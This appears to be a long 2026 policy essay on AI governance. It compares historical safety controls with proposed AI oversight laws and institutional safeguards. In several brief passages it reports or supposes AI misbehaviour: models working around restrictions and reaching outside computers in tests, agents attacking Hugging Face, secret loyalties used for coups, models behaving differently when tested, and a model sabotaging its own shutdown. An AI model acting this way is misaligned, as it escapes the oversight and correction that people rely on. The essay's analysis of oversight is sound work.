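Sacks is mainly worried about a company that dominates a market. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes a much worse outcome, in which a small group uses AI to seize a country. In the past, anyone who wanted to do this needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to keep the government running and engineers to maintain its equipment, and many of these people could refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group would need far less human cooperation.

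The researchers identify three dangers. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could secretly build such loyalty into a system that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most advanced systems and use them to plan a takeover, find weaknesses in military networks or design new weapons.

Exclusive access matters especially in this dispute because people can create it for good reasons. To stop China from stealing a model, a company might limit it to a handful of employees and tell the public little about what it can do. A national project might go further and classify everything. Each step would make theft harder, but it would also leave fewer people able to notice if leaders misused the model. The atomic energy monopoly kept material for bombs out of private hands, but its secrecy hid the plutonium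 injections.

No one has carried out an AI-enabled coup. One would require AI systems more capable and reliable than those of 2026, and it would succeed only if the rest of the government could not react in time. Still, the danger increases with the power of the AI, so people who expect extremely powerful systems have more reason to worry than sceptics do.

Having many developers would make a coup harder, because no group would have so large an advantage, but it would create other risks. Each developer would have a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up with the others. Spies would have more places from which to steal a model, and at least one developer would be more likely to make a serious mistake. If each developer had a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one such accident among twenty developers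 would be about 33 percent per year. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real risk and competitors might catch one another's mistakes. Several closely supervised developers may be safer than either one or twenty.

### Resilience instead of control

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) defend a different approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will end in superintelligence. AI performs much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, and they see this gap growing.

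They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society can withstand misuse even if some dangerous models are available, for example because hospitals fix their software quickly. Resilience spreads power among many institutions, and much of it would be worth having even if predictions about AI were wrong.

The backlog of software flaws on Anthropic's public list shows how much work building resilience would take. It would fail against a weapon like Bostrom's glass bomb, and it might come too late if AI research accelerated as quickly as Amodei fears.

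### Where the sides differ

Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". The summary is neat but slightly unfair to Amodei, who wrote in June that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also call the technology transformative, and nearly all the critics accept some rules.

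Lifland and Kapoor disagree more about how much time there is. If AI can soon improve itself without much human help, a legislature that waits for better evidence may act too late, which is a reason to give someone the power to stop development now. If organisations will take years to make full use of each advance, society has time to repair its defences and learn which controls work. Lifland and Kapoor could look at the same test results and still disagree, because the results measure what a model can do today, not how quickly the next models will arrive or how people will use them.

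The sides also differ over which mistake would be harder to correct. Supporters of control point out that nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it, whereas Congress can repeal a licensing law that proves unnecessary. Opponents reply that repeal is only dependable while people can still remove the government. A group with exclusive control of the most powerful AI might be able to prevent its removal, even if legislators had passed the licensing law in good faith.

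## What the cases share and where they differ

Congress could repeal an AI licensing law, but governments and companies have often kept controls long after the justification for them weakened. The table compares the historical cases with the American government's handling of AI models in 2026.

| Case | Danger claimed, and the evidence | Control sought | Outsiders who could check the claim | What happened to the power |
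|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Private owners of plutonium or uranium could build a bomb. Two destroyed cities proved what a bomb could do. | Government ownership of materials and plants, and secrecy for most data | Eighteen members of Congress, but almost nobody for secret medical research | Congress let in private companies in 1954 and broke up the AEC in 1974. The secrecy category remains. |
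| Bell telephones | Outside equipment could injure workers and disturb calls. Tests supported this, but AT&T could not prove actual harm. | A ban on outside equipment, then a compulsory box | Competitors, courts and the National Academy of Sciences | Public technical limits replaced the box in the late 1970s. |
| Aviation | Aircraft could collide or fail, as many had. | One agency for air traffic and safety rules | Crash investigators, NASA, courts and foreign regulators | The agency kept its powers but lost its duty to promote airlines. |
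| Soviet OGAS | Planning would become unmanageable, according to the project's promoter. | A national computer network for running the economy | Nobody independent, though rival ministries objected | The leadership never granted it. |
| Chile's Cybersyn | Nationalised industry had too few managers. | Daily factory data sent to Santiago | The press, which had little access to the system | A coup ended it in 1973. |
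| One-child policy | Population would outgrow resources, according to projections that held birth rates constant. | A limit of one child for most couples | A few specialists without computers | The government relaxed it in 1984 and ended it in 2016. |
| Encryption | Police and spies would lose access to messages. Some did, but officials exaggerated the number of locked phones. | Export licences and government-held keys | Researchers, companies, courts and a committee with security clearances | The government dropped most controls in 2000. |
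| AI models in 2026 | Models could help criminals attack computers, according to company tests and one jailbreak. | Licences for foreign users and a say over early customers | Rival companies and a British agency, but nobody for the government's reasoning | The licence rule lasted eighteen days. The government still claims the power behind it. |

Every danger in the table had some basis. The cases differ more in who could check the claim. The controls that went furthest beyond what the danger required were mostly ones that few outsiders could examine. OGAS is an exception, because rival ministries stopped it before it could do much harm.

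### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), studied state schemes that ended in disaster, such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania. He argued that a full-scale disaster needs four conditions:

1. Officials have simplified society into categories they can record and manage, as a census or a property map does. Scott calls this *legibility*.
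2. Planners have an uncritical faith that science can design a better social order, which he calls *high modernism*.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to force the design on people.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

China's one-child policy meets all four of Scott's conditions. Song Jian's equations reduced families to the number of people of each age, and birth planning workers kept records on individual women. Song's group believed it could calculate the right population for a century ahead. The Party could enforce the limit, and the Cultural Revolution had left few people able to object. Scott also stresses *mētis*, the practical knowledge people gain from experience. Liang Zhongtang's understanding of village life was an example.

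None of the other cases meets all four conditions. Air traffic control makes the sky highly legible, but Scott considers legibility alone an ordinary tool of government. The Clipper chip would have made private calls legible to the police, but Americans were free to attack the idea and refuse to buy the product. Chile had an elected government and an opposition strong enough to stop the country's trucks. Beer was also an unusual high modernist because he insisted that factories should solve their own problems. The Soviet Union comes closest to China, but its leaders were unwilling to force OGAS on their own ministries.

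Scott's account works less well for abuses inside a democracy. The United States had elections and a free press in 1945, when doctors began injecting hospital patients with plutonium. The patients could not resist because they did not know what was happening, and secrecy kept others from resisting for them. A single secret programme can reproduce Scott's last two conditions within a free country. Scott also chose schemes that had failed, so his book cannot show how often plans that meet all four conditions succeed.

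### Do emergency powers shrink back?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs tried to explain why controls outlast the crises that produce them. He found that American government grew suddenly during the world wars and the Great Depression, then shrank, but stayed larger than it would have been without those crises. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

Higgs argued that people in a crisis want quick action and know too little to judge it, so officials have more freedom than usual. Officials also prefer to commandeer what they need, because voters notice a tax more easily than the cost of a draft or a price control. The new agencies and legal precedents outlast the crisis, and by then people are used to them. His point about hidden costs fits the letter that took Fable 5 off the market. The letter cost the Treasury almost nothing, while Anthropic and its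 customers bore the loss.

Studies of government spending give the ratchet mixed support. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) examined American figures since 1800 and could clearly identify ratchets only for the First World War and the Depression. In *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, Durevall and Henrekson (2010) used two centuries of data from Sweden and Britain. They found some evidence of a ratchet in Britain, especially after the Second World War, but concluded that it was not a general cause of growth in spending.

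*Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2019) found some evidence from 69 countries between 1975 and 2015 that policies adopted in economic crises became permanent, whatever the ideology of later governments. *Crises and government* (2018) reports that governments were larger five years after a currency crisis and larger still after ten. In a ratchet, government size should jump and then partly recede, so growth that continues for a decade does not look much like one.

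Spending is also a poor measure of the reach of government authority, which was what Higgs cared about most. A secrecy law can restrict a whole science and cost very little. Research on states of emergency comes closer to measuring that reach. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations unlawful and found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their constitutions. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found the reverse during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more common among democracies. Surprisingly, the risk was higher in countries with a better rule of law.

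Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied sixty democracies and found them 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, raised the figure to 75 percent. Neither figure proves that emergencies cause the damage, because a leader who already wants to weaken democracy has a reason to declare one. The 2019 paper makes this point by comparing an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey and also links emergencies to faster democratic decline, but it leaves the same doubt about cause. *The Bound Executive*, which surveyed more than a hundred countries' responses to the pandemic, disputes the common belief that executives face few legal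 limits in a crisis.

The historical cases fit Higgs's argument unevenly. Atomic energy fits well, since the government gave up its monopoly on reactors but kept the secrecy category. AT&T's ban fits poorly, since it did not begin in a crisis and eventually disappeared. The FAA has kept its powers since 1958, but that is no sign of excess, because aircraft can still collide.

Export control is a better example than it first appears. The law behind the Commerce Department's export rules lapsed in 1994. President Clinton kept the rules in force by declaring a national emergency, which he renewed every year. The department used them to control encryption from the end of 1996. It relaxed the encryption rules in 2000, but the wider system remained in place, and Congress gave it a permanent legal basis in 2018. In 2026, the department used that system against Fable 5.

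### What the hazard required

Some technologies may need central authority whatever the politics of the country using them. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner gave the atomic bomb as the clearest example, because somebody has to guard it under a strict chain of command. He distinguished the authority needed to run a technical system from authority over the rest of society, and asked whether the first tends to spread into the second.

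Winner quoted *Policing Plutonium* (Ayres, 1975), which predicted that it would spread. The Atomic Energy Commission was considering letting companies separate plutonium from used reactor fuel and reuse it. Used fuel is so radioactive that anyone moving it needs massive lead containers, which deters thieves, but a few people could carry off separated plutonium. The commission's accounting rules allowed an error of 0.5 percent. At a plant handling ten tonnes a year, 50 kilograms could disappear within that margin, enough for about eight bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

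Ayres therefore predicted loyalty investigations, wiretaps and, after a theft, searches of whole cities or even martial law. Kerr-McGee, a company that processed nuclear fuel in Oklahoma, was already using lie detector tests to ask its workers whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters or had slept with a colleague. Ayres thought the growing stock of plutonium would in time create pressure for "a powerful central authority" and weaken the courts and legislatures that might restrain it.

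But this danger depended on whether companies would recycle plutonium, which nobody had yet decided. Ayres accepted that safeguards in the private nuclear industry had not seriously threatened civil liberties during its first two decades. A report quoted in the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Findings on Plutonium* concluded that the threat of theft would emerge only if companies began recycling plutonium or using highly enriched uranium. The United States put off commercial recycling in 1977. France has used recycled plutonium in power reactors since 1987 and remains a democracy. Ayres was probably right that plutonium needs heavy guarding, but the French experience suggests he was too pessimistic about how that guarding would affect the rest of society.

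In the other cases, too, people claimed more authority than the hazard required. Guarding plutonium did not require hiding medical experiments, protecting the telephone network did not require a device supplied by AT&T, and slowing population growth did not require a one-child rule. In aviation, the authority claimed was closer to what the hazard required, because aircraft sharing the same sky do need one traffic system.

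### War, dictatorship and commercial interest

War explains much about the atomic energy case. Relyea (1980–81) traces atomic secrecy to the Second World War, and the Army tried in its first bill to carry its wartime arrangements into peacetime. But Congress did not treat electronics or aircraft the same way, as the lawyer Oscar Ruebhausen pointed out in 1953. War therefore explains the origin of the secrecy better than its extent, and it explains little about telephones or China's birth limits.

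Authoritarian rule helps explain how harshly a government can enforce a control. No American agency could have sterilised more than twenty million people in a year, as China did. But the type of government does not explain every case, since the Soviet Union never built OGAS and the plutonium patients went unprotected in a democracy. Policy also varied within China, where the same government allowed two children in Yicheng and punished people elsewhere for having two.

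Commercial interest was strongest in the telephone case, where AT&T required the connecting box even though its own task force had called it an artificial barrier. But companies helped defeat the encryption controls because they wanted to sell better products, and Soviet ministries, which had no shareholders, defended their territory just as stubbornly. Widening the explanation to include every kind of self-interest would make it fit every case and leave it useless for prediction. Self-interest is more useful for explaining which remedy people choose once a danger exists. AT&T, for example, chose a box it could rent out, and Song's group chose a problem it knew how to calculate.

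### What a handful of cases can show

A few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. American aviation shows that a strong central authority can operate for decades without becoming tyrannical, and the AEC shows that elected oversight does not prevent every abuse. Cases can also show how something happens, such as how secrecy rules for nuclear weapons came to cover information that could lead to lawsuits or embarrassment.

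Even if the six cases had been drawn at random, they would be too few to estimate reliably how often safety appeals turn out to be excessive. If four of the six appeals had been excessive, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent. Most of the cases here are also American, and the cases influenced one another, as when Amodei used the FAA as his model for AI regulation.

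The link between outside checks and better results has two further weaknesses. A government that intends to abuse a power has good reason to shut outsiders out, so the lack of checks may partly result from that intent. Anyone comparing the cases also knows how they ended, and may judge the checks more generously in those that ended well.

### How far AI resembles the earlier cases

Atomic energy is the most popular comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works commonly note that AI is software, advances faster than nuclear technology, comes mainly from private companies and is harder to inspect. They also note that people agree less about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison can still supply useful concepts and warnings. This is reasonable,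 but the two technologies need to be more alike to justify copying what worked for nuclear technology than to take warning from what failed.

AI resembles encryption most closely once a model is out of its owner's control. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a pocket-sized terabyte drive, and unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen model can be copied as many times as the thief likes. But running a frontier model still takes expensive chips, whereas Zimmermann's encryption program ran on an ordinary computer.

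Before that point, AI is more like atomic energy. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre and many thousands of advanced chips, so several of the works Hatz reviewed propose controlling chips as governments control uranium and plutonium. One argues that this could make inspection about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. Others note that chips are harder to find because they give off no radiation. Controls on chips would also do little about a model that someone has already trained and released.

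Private ownership makes AI more like the telephone system than like nuclear power under the AEC, which owned the dangerous plants itself. Officials in 2026 depended on companies for much of what they knew about AI, as the FAA had depended on Boeing for what it knew about aircraft. But AI companies have rivals that can test their claims. AT&T had competitors too, but it controlled the network they needed to use.

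The speed of AI development has no close historical parallel. The FCC took about seven years to decide whether people could attach a cup to a telephone, while OpenAI matched Mythos on one test within three months. This speed strengthens the argument for acting before all the evidence is in. Governments may then have to rely on forecasts, as China's leaders did in 1980, although AI researchers can dispute one another's forecasts in public. The speed also means a restriction can become pointless within months if competitors reach the same ability.

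None of the earlier technologies could find its own way around a restriction. The 737 MAX's faulty software acted without the pilots' input, but it only repeated one response to a bad sensor. During tests in 2026, AI models worked around restrictions and reached other organisations' computers. The closest historical parallel is the Soviet managers and Chinese officials who gave their superiors false figures. If a model behaves differently in a test than in ordinary use, outside evaluators will face a problem similar to the one those superiors faced, and access to the model will only partly solve it.

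## Institutional safeguards the record supports

In July 2026 two bills reached the House of Representatives that would give officials clear powers over dangerous AI models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model. It would also make the largest developers hire licensed outside evaluators. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down after a serious incident. Neither had become law by early December. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block models, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, listed protections against misuse of that power. These texts, along with state and European law, contain some of the safeguards that worked in earlier cases and leave out others.

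### Powers granted in advance

When a legislature grants a power by statute, it can decide who holds the power and how far it extends. Congress did this well in 1958, when it gave the new aviation agency control over safety but not over routes and fares. A statute does not guarantee restraint. Congress also debated the 1946 Atomic Energy Act in public and still granted far too much secrecy. But without a statute, agencies improvise, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it applied export rules to a chatbot and it was unclear how far the department's authority went.

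Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that when Congress acts late and in reaction to a shock, it often hands more power to the executive. Leicht's example is the PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers about six weeks after the September 2001 attacks. Leicht would therefore prefer an imperfect AI law soon to a better one later.

The most valuable part of the FRONTIER Act may be a clause that makes its emergency orders the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other attempt. But the clause depends on the reason for the restriction, so an official who said the aim was to stop foreigners from copying a model could argue that it did not apply.

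The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is already a statute of this kind. It lets the European Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. When the Commission requests access to a model, it must state its legal basis and reasons. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, so there is almost no record of their use yet.

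### Published tests

When a test is published, every developer can see what it has to do, and outsiders can see whether officials treat two companies alike. The FCC's telephone registration rules are the best precedent, since any manufacturer could meet them. But the rules became outdated as technology changed, and AI changes much faster than telephones did.

A California bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as a rough measure of how dangerous they might be. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding because it spent longer reasoning before it answered. It almost certainly fell below the limit. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives this example and proposes instead regulating companies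 that spend a great deal on AI, whatever size their models are.

The FRONTIER Act combines both approaches. It covers models above 10²⁶ operations and reserves its strictest duties for companies that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Officials could raise these thresholds, but if a cheap model below them turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could lower them. The bill also requires a technical assessment before the Secretary makes an emergency finding, but only if the Secretary has published methods for one, so a Secretary who never published any would never have to do the assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring publication.

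A test's questions could stay secret, since publishing them might help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. These objections don't apply to the rest of the test. Outside experts with security clearances could check the questions, as such experts checked the evidence in the 1996 encryption study.

### Evaluators who can see the evidence

An independent evaluator helps only if it has enough access to contradict the people it is checking. In 1970 the National Academy of Sciences had that access and found an alternative to the box AT&T required. The Boeing 737 MAX is evidence against relying on evaluators who work for the company, since the employees who certified it on the government's behalf reported to Boeing's managers.

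Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Large developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the plan behind the FRONTIER Act as a dramatic expansion of that idea. Under the bill, licensed evaluators could see a company's unredacted records, question its staff and examine its systems, including models it used only internally. They would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the report first.

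King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers this to fixing technical standards in law, because evaluators can change their methods as models change. The drawback of this flexibility is that the bill asks evaluators to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree about that. Industry critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* object that the audits are too aggressive.

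A more serious problem is that each company would choose its own licensed evaluator and could pick the most lenient. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random, and that the industry pay them through a common fund.

There is unusually good evidence that auditors can report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that was really over the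 limit, and the factories then polluted less. The effect might be smaller for AI, because smoke is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

The FRONTIER Act has a weaker remedy. The government would revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had approved turned out to be badly protected, unless it had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Revocation might come too late, and the bill also protects evaluators from nearly all lawsuits.

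### Regulators, promoters and investigators

A regulator that also has to promote an industry has a reason to ignore bad news about it. The Atomic Energy Commission did this with the Fermi reactor. Changing the regulator's official purpose is not enough. The FAA lost its duty to promote airlines in 1996 but still deferred to Boeing twenty years later. Investigators also need to be independent of the regulator, as the NTSB is of the FAA.

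American AI policy has little separation of either kind. The FRONTIER Act would put a new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, issue emergency orders and decide a developer's first appeal against them. Neither House bill creates an accident investigator. Leicht would like one that can demand evidence but not regulate, or outside organisations with the same access. The second idea has already been tried on a small scale. Two outside research groups, Redwood Research and METR, examined what went wrong when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

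A new board modelled on the NTSB would be less secure than the NTSB once was, because of the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the President's power to dismiss members of independent agencies. Congress could instead place investigators in the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head the President cannot dismiss. Congress could not let the office enforce the law, but investigators do not need that power. The FRONTIER Act already calls for the office to report each year on whether the evaluators are independent.

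Some proposals for a single national AI project apply the same principle inside the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends having one team estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development and another manage the risk. This would help against wishful thinking, but less against pressure from the project's director, since both teams would presumably report to the director.

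### Limits on secrecy

US rules now prohibit what officials did in the 1940s, when they classified medical experiments to avoid lawsuits. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. President Nixon issued a similar rule in 1972.

The rule is sound but hard to enforce. People usually need a clearance to know that a document exists and challenge its classification. The agency that classified it hears the challenge first, and judges rarely overrule officials on national security. A later President could also rewrite the order without Congress's approval. The rule covers only classification, so an agency can avoid it by declining to publish a document.

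Secrecy can also shift power within the government. Leicht warns that once officials classify the important facts about AI models, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions. Civilian agencies and Congress then have less say, and even more of the work is done in secret.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish every final order and explain any redactions. It would not require the Secretary to publish the provisional orders that come first, but congressional committees would receive a copy within three days. The bill would also exempt the evaluators' reports from freedom of information requests, although companies would have to publish redacted versions. Congress could strengthen the bill by writing the 2009 rule into it. A President could then not change the rule alone, and the rule would cover redactions as well as classified documents.

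### Reasons, appeals and courts

When officials have to give written reasons, other people can test those reasons. The Hush-A-Phone's manufacturer won in 1956 because a court could compare the FCC's reasons with the facts. Courts are less dependable when the evidence is secret and the feared harm is enormous, as the *Progressive* case showed. They are also slow, and a model that helps criminals attack hospitals could do great damage before a court rules.

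The FAA avoids this problem by grounding an aircraft first and hearing the appeal afterwards. Both House bills do the same, but differ a good deal in what happens next.

| | Commerce Department letter, 12 June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None stated | Imminent risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown |
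| Reasons | None | A preliminary basis at first, then written findings | A report to Congress, with no deadline |
| Time limit | "Until further notice" | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None |
| First appeal | None offered | A hearing at the Commerce Department, with a decision within 30 days | A petition within 48 hours, with a decision within five days |
| Court review | An ordinary lawsuit | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | A petition to an appeals court within 60 days |

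The FRONTIER Act has the stronger safeguards of the two bills. At the hearing, the government would have to show the developer all the information it had relied on and prove that the evidence was adequate. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But for up to 45 days, no court could consider whether the danger was real. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar episode could begin and end before a judge looked at the evidence.

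Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could challenge an order in court immediately, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime, and the order would have no automatic expiry. If the department ignored a petition for five days, the petition would count as refused. The list of incidents is very broad. It includes a model pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, which might describe a chatbot that ignores an instruction. However, the bill does require a proportionate response. The bill would not have covered the Fable 5 jailbreak, because nobody had used it to cause an incident.

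Anthropic proposes that the agency should have to sue before it could restrict a model. In an emergency it could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would suit Anthropic, which the agency would regulate, but it is still a good idea because the official who issued the order would no longer benefit from delay, as AT&T once did. A judge would need technical help to decide within two or three weeks, and the licensed evaluators could provide it.

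### Sunset clauses and votes to end a power

A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. None of the historical cases included one, but the PATRIOT Act did. Congress set sixteen of the act's surveillance provisions to expire in 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the other two, along with a 2004 power to monitor foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a foreign group.

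One of the temporary provisions, Section 215, let investigators obtain business records. The NSA secretly used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011 before the public knew about the collection. The former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked the details in 2013, so the program was public by the next deadline, in 2015. That May an appeals court ruled that the bulk collection went beyond what the law allowed, as ZwillGen's *Three Provisions of PATRIOT Act Expired* (2015) recounts. The powers lapsed for a day, and Congress then renewed them with new limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. The deadline forced Congress to decide, but the public knew what the decision was about only because of the leak.

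The powers lapsed again on 15 March 2020 because, according to EFF, the civil liberties group, legislators had failed to agree on wider reforms. The next day the Senate passed a 77-day extension (Congressional Record, 2020). In May it voted 80 to 16 to revive the powers until December 2023 (JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020) describes the bill), but President Trump threatened a veto and the House did not approve the Senate's version. The lapse was only partial. The Justice Department told two senators that the law had returned to its October 2001 wording, with exceptions, and investigators could keep using the expired powers in cases begun before the deadline.

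The National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows what happens when the person who holds a power can renew it. An emergency expires after a year, but the President can extend it without Congress's approval, and Presidents have extended the 1979 emergency over Iran more than forty times. Originally, Congress could end an emergency by a simple majority in both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote the President has no chance to veto. Congress had to rewrite the Act, and ending an emergency now takes either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

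If the president vetoes a resolution to end an emergency, thirty-four senators can keep the emergency going by blocking an override. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, short of the two-thirds required. Congress ended the pandemic emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution.

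The final orders in the FRONTIER Act fall between these two models. They end after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew them any number of times. Each renewal needs a new written finding based on current facts, and a court can review it. This is much stricter than the President's yearly renewal of an emergency, but Congress never has to agree. Requiring Congress to approve a second renewal would put the burden on the people who want to keep the restriction. *Chadha* would not prevent this, because Congress would be passing an ordinary law to extend the order. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no limit, and neither bill would itself expire.

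### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders often depend on insiders to tell them what to look for, as Congress did in the case of the withheld advice on the Fermi reactor. Legal protection helps insiders speak up, but it does not always work. Boeing's certification staff found this even after Congress strengthened their protection in 2020.

AI companies have had similar problems. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice. Its executives also reportedly dismissed internal warnings before its agents began hacking outside systems, which suggests that some employees saw the danger early but had no effective way to act on it.

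California's law, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on catastrophic risks and makes large developers set up an anonymous reporting channel for them. It does not cover most other staff, who may also see something alarming. The European Union extended its general whistleblower law to breaches of the AI Act in August. Anthropic proposes protecting contractors as well as employees and banning contracts that stop people from reporting to the government.

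The House bills have no whistleblower section. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a serious incident confidentially, so an employee could too, but nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee it suspected of reporting. The bill would also override state laws that impose new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. It does not specify whether California's whistleblower rules would survive, so a court would probably have to decide.

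### Access for several branches and suppliers

If only the President's officials can use the most capable AI, Congress and the courts may be unable to tell when those officials misuse it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues recommend giving access to people in both the executive and the legislature, including legislators from all the major parties. For dangerous abilities, such as military research, they would limit access to a few trusted bodies and have several of those bodies monitor how the abilities are used. The record of the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy partly supports giving legislators access, although its members became too supportive of nuclear power to use their access well.

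Davidson and colleagues also want the armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden flaw or secret loyalty in one company's systems could not disable or capture all the forces. Two weapons makers that relied on the same company's model would not count as independent. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows a more ordinary benefit of having several suppliers, since the military could turn to OpenAI when it disliked Anthropic's terms.

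No current American AI law or major bill does much of this. Trump's June order gave executive agencies early access to models but gave Congress none. The FRONTIER Act would send congressional committees copies of emergency orders and the technical assessments behind them. These would help the committees question officials but not test a model themselves.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a rough proposal that its author does not plan to pursue, takes shared control furthest. Nine countries would found a joint project to build AI that could do almost any job. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions, but releasing a model's weights would need a two-thirds vote and the consent of six founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. The Clipper chip also split a key, but two offices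 of the same government held the halves. The leaders of all nine countries could shut down the data centres. The treaty would be temporary, and permanent arrangements would be due within five years of success or by 2045, whichever came first. The plan's weak point is that half the data centres would be on American soil, where the other eight countries would have trouble enforcing anything.

### Where the safeguards conflict

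Wider access makes theft more likely because each new user is another person a spy could bribe or hack. For most purposes, governments can reduce this risk by letting people use a model without giving them its weights, and by recording what they do with it. A few outside auditors will still need riskier access, including to the training data, to check whether a model has a secret loyalty.

Anthropic would also let the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that a model was too dangerous, and not on its own assessment of risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But it would make a captured evaluator much more harmful, since an agency that could see the danger might have no legal basis for acting. Anyone who adopts this limit should therefore also adopt random assignment of evaluators. The FRONTIER Act's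 provision for extra assessments at the government's request would also help.

Sunset clauses can backfire in a similar way. If the whole FRONTIER Act expired after five years, the clause stopping the President from using other laws would expire with it, and officials could again send letters like the one of 12 June. Congress would do better to apply the sunset only to the power to issue orders and make the limits on the executive permanent.

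### Which safeguards have the strongest support

Published technical limits have the clearest historical support, because they replaced the protective device that AT&T had required between its network and customers' equipment. Independent evaluation and investigation have the broadest support, with evidence from telephones, aviation and encryption. The Gujarat experiment adds evidence about how to choose and pay evaluators.

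The evidence for court review is more mixed, since the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases both ended without a final ruling, but the prospect of losing may have encouraged officials to compromise. A sunset clause is weaker when legislators are not well informed, as the renewals of 2010 and 2011 showed, so it works best alongside evaluators and whistleblowers.

Sharing advanced AI among branches of government is the safeguard with the least evidence. It addresses a danger that would come from systems more capable than those of 2026, and its only close precedent is the Joint Committee.
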